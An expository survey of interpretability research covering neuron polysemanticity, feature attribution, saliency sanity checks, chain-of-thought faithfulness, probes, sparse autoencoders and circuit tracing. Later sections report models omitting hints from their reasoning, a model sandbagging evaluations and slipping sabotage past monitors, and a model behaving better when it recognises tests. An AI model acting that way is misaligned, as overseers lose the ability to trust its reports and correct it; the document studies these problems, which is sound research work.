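A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activations. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so it has only one pole to interpret. In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two numbers calculated from the input. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two poles can mean different things. If a neuron were strongly positive for the names of ships and strongly negative for tax law, an auditor who counted poles would record two, each with one clear meaning, even though they belong to a single neuron with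 two unrelated meanings.

The 1.7% and the 90% differ in the model, the unit, the tools and the criterion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who admires the essay, also objects that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from one to the other. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are a better comparison, because both describe the same unchanged network. The sample is also large enough that chance would move a result of 70% by only about four points either way. But the tools improved between the two audits and the criterion became looser, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the rise.

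*NeuronScope* (2026), a system that uses several AI agents to explain neurons, shows how much the criterion matters. It breaks each explanation into single conditions and groups these into clusters of meaning. In layer 5 of the model Llama-3.1-8B, one version of it found about five clusters per neuron. One neuron, for example, could have a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's count, because the models are different. But a method that looks for distinct meanings will tend to find more of them than a person looking for one main function.

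Cammarata concedes much of this. In a note on the 90% figure, he says that it depends on the layer, on what counts as a single thing, and on how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and he asks people to treat it as a rough guide. He adds that some of the apparent mixing comes from the audit tool. Because the tool used only the text before a word, it did not detect that some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat". The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), notes that he presents the idea as a working hypothesis and does not claim to have explained every mixture in every model.

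### Objections and later evidence

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

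The cat and car neuron, 4e:55, shows what he might have in mind. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. This is a weaker claim than calling it simply a V detector. If a cat's face excites the neuron more than an equally sharp V on a plain background does, the label "V shape" leaves out part of what the neuron responds to, and a person tracing a calculation through it still has to ask whether the image contained a cat.

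Searching for a common description after the fact is also risky, because a clever person can find one for almost any two things. Cats and cars, for example, both have a pair of shiny round spots at the front. A proposed description is credible when it predicts responses to new inputs, which is why the pool table is stronger evidence than the cats. One case in the essay comes close to such a test. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly for "pr", but also for some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

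The essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), appeared on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, study a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and replace "meanings" with "modes". To find a neuron's modes, they trace which earlier parts of the network drive it on a given occasion and which later parts use its output, then group the occasions on which the neuron works in a similar way. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They also report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

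Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% to zero on every run. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But the loss is an average, so losing a behaviour that depends on weak activations and appears once in ten thousand texts would hardly change it.

Researchers had AI agents write a sentence or two describing each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. That is impressive for such short descriptions, but random texts make the test easy. If a neuron fires in one ordinary passage out of a thousand and the model is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would produce about fifty false alarms for each real case. A harder test used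 the descriptions to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted the simulated values, they repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired, but this result covers only strong activations.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, so work from other groups counts for more. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported in the first half of the year that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking tool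 John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### What would decide between the accounts

Both accounts allow a neuron to respond to a cat and a car, so finding more such neurons doesn't show which account is right. Splitting them successfully doesn't show it either. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same image network and separated some of its polysemantic neurons into simpler features. Superposition predicts that this should be possible, but a genuine V detector could also be split into V-shaped cats and V-shaped cars, just as you could split "red" into red apples and red buses.

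The accounts differ more clearly about what happens when a network has too few neurons. Under superposition, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things, provided that those things rarely occur together. Under recursive generalization, each neuron should respond to a broader category, which Cammarata says he saw in his image networks. However, he judged the neurons himself. The evidence would be more convincing if people sorted the neurons into broad categories and arbitrary mixtures without knowing the network's size or which theories were being tested.

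One could also train the same network many times from different random weights. If the groupings are arbitrary, the cat should share a neuron with the car in one network and with the violin in the next. *Signal in the Noise* gives some evidence against arbitrary groupings. It reports that two small language models shared patterns of interference between seemingly unrelated features, and that interventions based on these patterns also changed the behaviour of larger models from other families. A supporter of superposition could reply that features can share space with little interference when they seldom occur together, and that these will be the same features for models trained on similar text. Recurring groups would therefore favour Cammarata only if their members were also alike in content, or if the record of training showed one growing out of another. Cammarata reports that when he retrained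 the original InceptionV1 and followed its least legible neurons, they did spread into neighbouring features.

How readable neurons are may vary between networks, between layers, and between strong and weak activations of a single neuron. If most neurons are readable, anyone who wants to inspect a model has less need to train a second network to translate the first.

Nanda's main worry would remain even if every neuron were correctly labelled, because two neurons with plain meanings can have a joint effect that neither label suggests. He joked to reporters, according to Hindustan Times, that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. In the network that sorted the coloured objects, the labels "red" and "cylinder" were clear, but the answer depended entirely on how the network combined them.

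In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested how useful neuron labels are on their own. They chose neurons by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

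## Explaining an output without opening the network

A loan applicant wants to know why the bank's model turned her down, and a radiologist wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. Like many people who want an explanation, they don't need to know what each neuron does. Several methods are meant to answer questions like theirs by relating an output to the input, the training data, or an explanation that the model itself writes.

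An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it matches the model's true reasoning process. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) takes this definition of faithfulness from earlier work. A heat map that highlights a cat's ears is a plausible explanation of the label "cat" whether or not the network used them. Faithfulness is harder to check because we need some independent knowledge of how the network reached its output.

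| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | A network, an input and a class | A slope for each pixel | Which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | The same, plus a baseline input | A share for each pixel | How much of the score's difference from the baseline comes from each pixel? |
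| Class activation map | An image network, an image and a class | A coarse heat map | Where in the image was the evidence for this class? |
| LIME | The outputs for many altered copies of an input | A small linear model | Which features matter most close to this input? |
| Shapley values | The outputs with different sets of features present | A share for each feature | How should one divide the score among the features? |
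| Counterfactual explanation | An input and a desired output | An altered input | What change would have led to the other output? |
| Training-data influence | An output and the training data | A number for each training example | Which examples pushed the network towards this output? |

### Slopes and heat maps

Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Gradient saliency keeps the weights fixed and calculates the slope of a class score S with respect to each pixel of the input x:

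E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x

A slope can be zero even though the feature mattered. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so gradient saliency assigns the input no importance, although the output would have been 0 if x had been 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x̄ to the actual input, and multiplying by the distance:

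E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). With a baseline of 1, the attribution would be 0, and the mathematics doesn't determine which baseline is right. For images, people often use an all-black picture as the baseline, so black pixels get an attribution of zero, even those that show a black cat.

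Class activation maps use the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose activations form a stack of grids called feature maps. Each feature map shows where some pattern occurs in the image. The original method requires a network that averages each feature map Aₖ to a single number and calculates the class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Adding up the maps with the same weights, Σ wₖAₖ, shows which regions contributed to the score. Grad-CAM works with other architectures because it weights each feature map by the average slope of the score with respect to that map. It also sets negative totals to zero. The results are blurry because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels.

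Guided Backpropagation produces much sharper pictures. It calculates the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the input. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map.

### Changing the input and looking again

LIME needs only the ability to run the network. It makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting random words, and records the output for each. It then fits a linear model to the results, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this model are the explanation. A linear model can approximate the network well for inputs very similar to the original, but it misses cases where the effect of one word depends on another.

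Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Applied to a network, the method treats the input features as the partners. It adds them one at a time, records how much each changes the network's score, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

Suppose a classifier scores how wrong an act is, from 0 to 1, and gives "He hit the man in self-defence" a score of 0.5. The score is 0.9 with only "hit the man", and 0.3 with only "in self-defence" or with neither phrase.

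| Order | Change from "hit the man" | Change from "in self-defence" |
|---|---|---|
| "hit the man" first | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| "in self-defence" first | +0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley value (the average) | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.5 and 0.3. A reader might conclude from the −0.2 that deleting the plea of self-defence would raise the score by 0.2, but it would raise it by 0.4, to 0.9. A second classifier might give 0.5 for the full sentence, 0.7 for the blow alone, 0.1 for the plea alone and 0.3 for neither. Its Shapley values are the same, but deleting the plea raises its score only to 0.7. If a website removes every post that scores above 0.8, deleting the plea would get the post removed under the first classifier but not under the second.

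Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP, the usual way of calculating Shapley values for machine learning, relies on sampling. The user also has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP typically substitutes values from other examples in the data.

A counterfactual explanation is more direct. It might tell the loan applicant that the bank would have approved her if her income had been £3,000 higher, and anyone with access to the model can check this by rerunning it with that income. However, a smaller loan or a different postcode might also have changed the decision, and whoever gives the explanation chooses which of these changes she hears about. For images, the smallest change that flips a label is often a faint pattern that people can't see, which explains very little.

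### Tracing an output to training examples

Influence methods give the kind of explanation a doctor gives by citing earlier patients. If θ₋ᵢ stands for the weights that training would have produced without example i, the influence of that example on the output for x is

f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₋ᵢ)

Retraining a large network once for every example would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the difference, usually from gradients.

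Even the exact difference can be hard to interpret. In the two-weight network described earlier, the output for input 1 ended at 0.53 if the training example with input 1 came first and at 0.71 if it came second. Without that example, the output would have been 0.49, so the example's influence was 0.04 in the first order and 0.22 in the second. Different starting weights can also change which examples matter. An influence score therefore describes only one training run, although it could still help someone find the annotators' labels behind a particular moral verdict.

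### Scrambling the weights

By 2018 researchers had many ways to draw heat maps and often chose between them by how good the maps looked. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test. If a map explains what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on photographs with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the maps after each stage. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

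Randomising the weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but hardly changed those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. For a white digit on a black background, multiplying almost any set of gradients by the pixels will produce something shaped like the digit.

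In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. They trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels and compared their heat maps with those of properly trained networks. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some of the heat maps.

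Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods failed the test because of the choice of pictures. If a digit is the only thing in the image, an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, and an accurate method would then draw similar maps for the trained and untrained networks. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. They concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

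Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that pure noise scores very well on the 2018 test, because two independent patterns of noise have nothing in common. They also noted that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the randomisation. When they covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the 2018 test.

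The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) still presents the test as a necessary condition, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of map. Because noise can pass the test, passing is weak evidence for a method. A failure is more informative if the picture contains several things the network could have used.

### What attributions leave open

The two self-defence classifiers had the same Shapley values but responded differently when the plea was missing. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions Φⱼ add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

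Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

Completeness alone can make an attribution uninformative, even with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives a score of 0.5 both to an applicant who earns £30,000 and to the baseline, an income of zero. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But the score might be rising steeply, falling or flat around £30,000, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether a pay rise would help.

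Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's problem as a choice between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near her input, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case chances of choosing correctly when the first or the second hypothesis is true. For any rule that uses only the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss would do just as well. The theorem requires a class of models that can behave one way near the input and quite differently far from it, and ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

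This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't settle how attributions perform on networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions could show two things: whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. The image result may understate how useful heat maps are, because the test treated single pixels as features and people look at whole regions.

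Their alternative is to choose a specific question and run the network repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials would detect this more than 90% of the time for a single feature. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials. The method works only for questions somebody thinks to ask. An auditor can delete "in self-defence" from a thousand sentences, but she won't discover a dependence on spelling unless she also varies the spelling.

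*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, one trained network may rely on the first and an equally good one on the second. The paper proposes combining attributions from several models, but this describes the group better than it explains the one model that made the decision.

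### The model's own account

A language model can also write out its reasons. Reasoning models produce a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can follow this text, but it may leave out what determined the answer, as people's sincere accounts of their own choices sometimes do.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where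 it had an effect, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer. When training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 40% to 90%. They acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but hints presented as their own earlier answer only 36% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader criterion for acknowledgement. The criterion can change the result substantially, since two ways of judging the same texts from one Qwen model gave 68% and 99%.

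People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time and the answer about 29%. A companion analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that in 55% of 10,506 cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not.

Zaman and Srivastava object that a missing hint may only show that an explanation is incomplete, since a few paragraphs can't cover everything in a calculation spread over billions of weights. They replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many cases the answer changed, so the written steps had mattered even though they didn't mention the hint. When they sampled the reasoning sixteen times with the professor hint, one small model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while two others stayed below 50%. Extra attempts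 made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

This shows that the hint test can't by itself prove that a chain of thought is unrelated to the answer. But the hint changed the answer, so an explanation without it omits what a person checking the decision most needs to know. A user also normally sees only one explanation rather than sixteen.

Companies that monitor their models want the reasoning to reveal misconduct, even if it isn't fully faithful. This property is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reported that monitorability had fallen from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform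 on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. The model card called the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because it is harder to monitor.

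Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more calculation between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI says it wants to keep chains of thought monitorable, but that its results show the need for ways to audit more than what a model writes.

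## Reading what happens inside the network

Instead of relying on a model's own account, researchers can read its activations while it runs, change some of them, and see whether the output changes. The results are easy to overstate, because a network may contain information that it never uses, and researchers may prove that it uses some information without learning how.

The network that sorted coloured objects is small enough to write out in full. These are the activations of its three hidden neurons and the final score for each object. A score above zero counts as 1.

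| Object | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Red box | 1.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.80 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.66 |
| Blue box | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

### Probes

To find out whether the network represents colour, a researcher can train a linear probe, a small classifier that computes w·h + b from the activations h and answers "red" if the result is above zero. Training adjusts only w and b, not the network. Neuron C's activation is at least 0.4 for the red objects and at most 0.3 for the blue ones, so a probe that uses only C, with a weight of 1 and b = −0.35, is right every time. But deleting C changes none of the network's four answers. The probe shows that C contains information about colour, but it can't show that the network needs C to sort the objects.

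A probe on a real network can also succeed too easily. Google's Gemma-2-2B has hidden states of 2,304 numbers. Unless the data contain unlucky coincidences, a linear probe on that many numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 2,305 examples. Researchers therefore test a probe on examples they held back, and may train a second one on shuffled labels for comparison. But the held-back examples usually resemble the training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted in December 2025, describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

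### Removing and swapping activations

Ablation, which Nanda and colleagues used on the addition networks, tests whether a network depends on a component. The researcher sets the component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Removing B raises the blue cylinder's score from −0.66 to 0.81, so the network wrongly answers 1. The network therefore relies on B to reject blue cylinders.

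The result for C is less clear. Setting C to zero lowers the red cylinder's score from 0.87 to 0.24, while setting it to its average of 0.4 lowers the score only to 0.52. The answer is still 1 in both cases. So whether C counts as "used" depends on whether we look at the score or the answer, and the size of its effect depends on the value that replaces it. In large networks, finding no effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair.

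Activation patching changes what a component contains instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. Suppose the prompts are "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the answer score measures how strongly the model favours "Paris" over "Rome". The score is 2.0 for the first prompt and −1.0 for the second. Copying one component from the second run lowers the first score to 1.4. The component's share of the difference is

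(2.0 − 1.4) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.6 / 3.0 = 0.2

so it carries a fifth of what separates the two prompts.

These shares don't have to add up to 1. Suppose the score is the larger of two activations, and both are 2.0 on the first prompt and −1.0 on the second. Copying either one alone from the second prompt leaves the score at 2.0, which gives each a share of 0, so someone who patched one activation at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Copying both lowers the score to −1.0, a share of 1.

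Patching shows that the network uses whatever differs in that component between the two prompts, but the researcher still has to work out what that difference is. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, for example, differ in age and material as well as location. A patch can also put the network into a state that no input produces. If we copy A's activation from the red box into the run on the red cylinder, A is at 1.4 while C is at 0.9, a combination that none of the four objects gives. Finally, a researcher who tries thousands of components on one pair of prompts will probably find some that matter only for that pair, so the researcher needs to check the results on new prompts.

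### Sparse autoencoders

To use any of these methods, a researcher must first have an idea of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to provide candidate features. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores its features as overlapping directions. If so, researchers could use an SAE to try to recover all the directions at once.

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder first calculates the strength of each feature from the activation vector x:

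fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

A decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, which keeps most features at zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ so that training can't lower it just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

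The sparsity penalty affects which features training finds. Suppose x = (1, 1), where the first number represents red and the second cylinder, and λ is 0.1. The SAE can rebuild x exactly from a "red" feature and a "cylinder" feature, each with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 0.2. It can also rebuild x from a single "red cylinder" feature that points along the diagonal, with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 0.14. If red cylinders are common, training tends to favour the single feature, even if the next layer reads colour and shape separately, because the loss doesn't depend on what the network later does with x. An SAE feature is therefore evidence that some information is present, but testing whether the network uses that information requires changing the feature and observing the output.

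In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported on three SAEs for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Other features responded to security flaws in code, to flattery and to lying. Changing the strength of features changed what the model wrote, so the network used at least some of them.

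Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to read too much into a feature for lying, because a model can represent lying without telling any lies. They also had trouble measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. They could show that strong activity in the Golden Gate feature meant that the text was about the bridge, but the feature might also be inactive when the text mentioned the bridge. Likewise, an auditor who sees no activity in the lying feature can't tell whether the concept is absent or the feature missed it. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

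### Good scores from random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by scrambling the network's weights, and other researchers have since done the same with SAEs. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to predict which tokens activated the feature. In the larger models, its predictions were about as accurate for features from the random copies as for those from the trained models. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it occurred.

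The control suggests that an SAE can find a "bridge" feature even in a network that has learned nothing, because a network with fixed random weights still responds to the word "bridge" fairly consistently. Heap and colleagues did find one difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. They also mention a study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

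In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They fixed the directions dᵢ at random values in one version and the encoder's weights at random values in another. In a third, they let the directions move during training but kept them fairly close to their random starting points. These versions scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

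| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model through its features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In another experiment, they generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could count how many an SAE recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE found only 7–9% of the features, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 43%. The SAEs mainly found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

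Despite these results, an SAE can find the true features under good conditions. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, though another type, BatchTopK, closely matched only three. The third version also left a good deal of room for learning, since a direction could turn by up to 37° from its random starting point. But a real language model has no list of true features to check against, so an engineer can't tell from a high score whether the SAE has found them.

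### Tracing a calculation

Even a correct list of features would not show how the network computes later features from earlier ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAEs make this hard to trace, because an SAE feature is typically a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Following one feature through a layer therefore means following all of those neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features in between.

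In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to build a "replacement model" for an 18-layer language model. They then drew an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. Each node is an active feature, and the number on each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another.

Suppose the model completes the prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Lima is the" with "sol". The numbers here are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. A "Lima" feature has a strength of 2.0 and a connection of 0.6 to a "Peru" feature, so it adds 1.2 to "Peru". A "capital" feature adds 0.5, and a bias of −0.2 brings the total to 1.5. "Peru" has a connection of 0.8 to the score for "sol", so it adds 1.2 to that score, whereas "Lima" adds only 0.1 directly. The graph then indicates that the model first worked out the country and then its currency, rather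 than simply recalling "sol" as a word that goes with "Lima".

Of the methods described so far, only circuit tracing is meant to show how an answer is computed. But the graph describes the replacement model, which might compute the same answer in a different way from the original. Researchers therefore test the graph's predictions on the original model. If they suppress "Peru" there, for example, "sol" should become less likely.

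Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied circuit tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model's account of how it adds two numbers is very different from how it actually adds them. Circuit tracing has also produced evidence that language models plan some of what they write in advance.

A replacement model may not always be necessary. Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and they used gradients to trace circuits through the original neurons. This avoids the transcoder's errors, although a gradient also only approximates the effect of a large change.

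OpenAI has tried to make circuits easier to trace by training weight-sparse transformers, small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. A neuron has a billion paths leading to it from three layers back if each neuron takes input from 1,000 neurons in the previous layer, but only 125 if each takes input from five. The drawback is the compute this training requires. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports some progress on models that are interpretable by design but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the largest models. Understanding a small model also doesn't explain the decisions of a different model that a company already sells.

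### The turn to narrower aims

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In its December 2025 post, the team said it had been disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own, and would focus on specific safety problems.

One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. In hindsight, it didn't know how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. It learned more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. SAEs also worked poorly when researchers used them to try to make a model forget something.

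The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which gave them a direction for "this is a test", and subtracted that direction while the model worked. The rate rose to about 8%. SAEs, despite years of work on them, did not beat this simple subtraction, which is called steering. One possible confound, judged unlikely in the post, is that the direction itself contains something that makes a model misbehave.

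The post credits Chris Potts of Stanford, among others, with making many of its points earlier. Critics of SAEs also argue that many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a good reconstruction doesn't show which features the network uses. Greater sparsity makes the features easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate. If a concept is missing from the SAE, it may be missing from the model, or the SAE may just have had no room for it. These critics think that the field committed to SAEs in 2024 before anyone had shown that they worked better than the alternatives. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, simple methods such as prompting later did better than SAEs.

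Some researchers defend SAEs on each of these points. According to a later reply to AxBench, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The DeepMind post cites a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, except when the data were only in English. The DeepMind researchers still consider SAEs a powerful way to discover things that nobody thought to look for. In one project, researchers studying why models produce false facts came across features that seemed to track whether the model had any information about a person or thing. Changing these features could make a model give false facts about something unfamiliar, or answer "I don't know" to an easy question. A probe would also have detected this, but only if somebody had already thought of training one.

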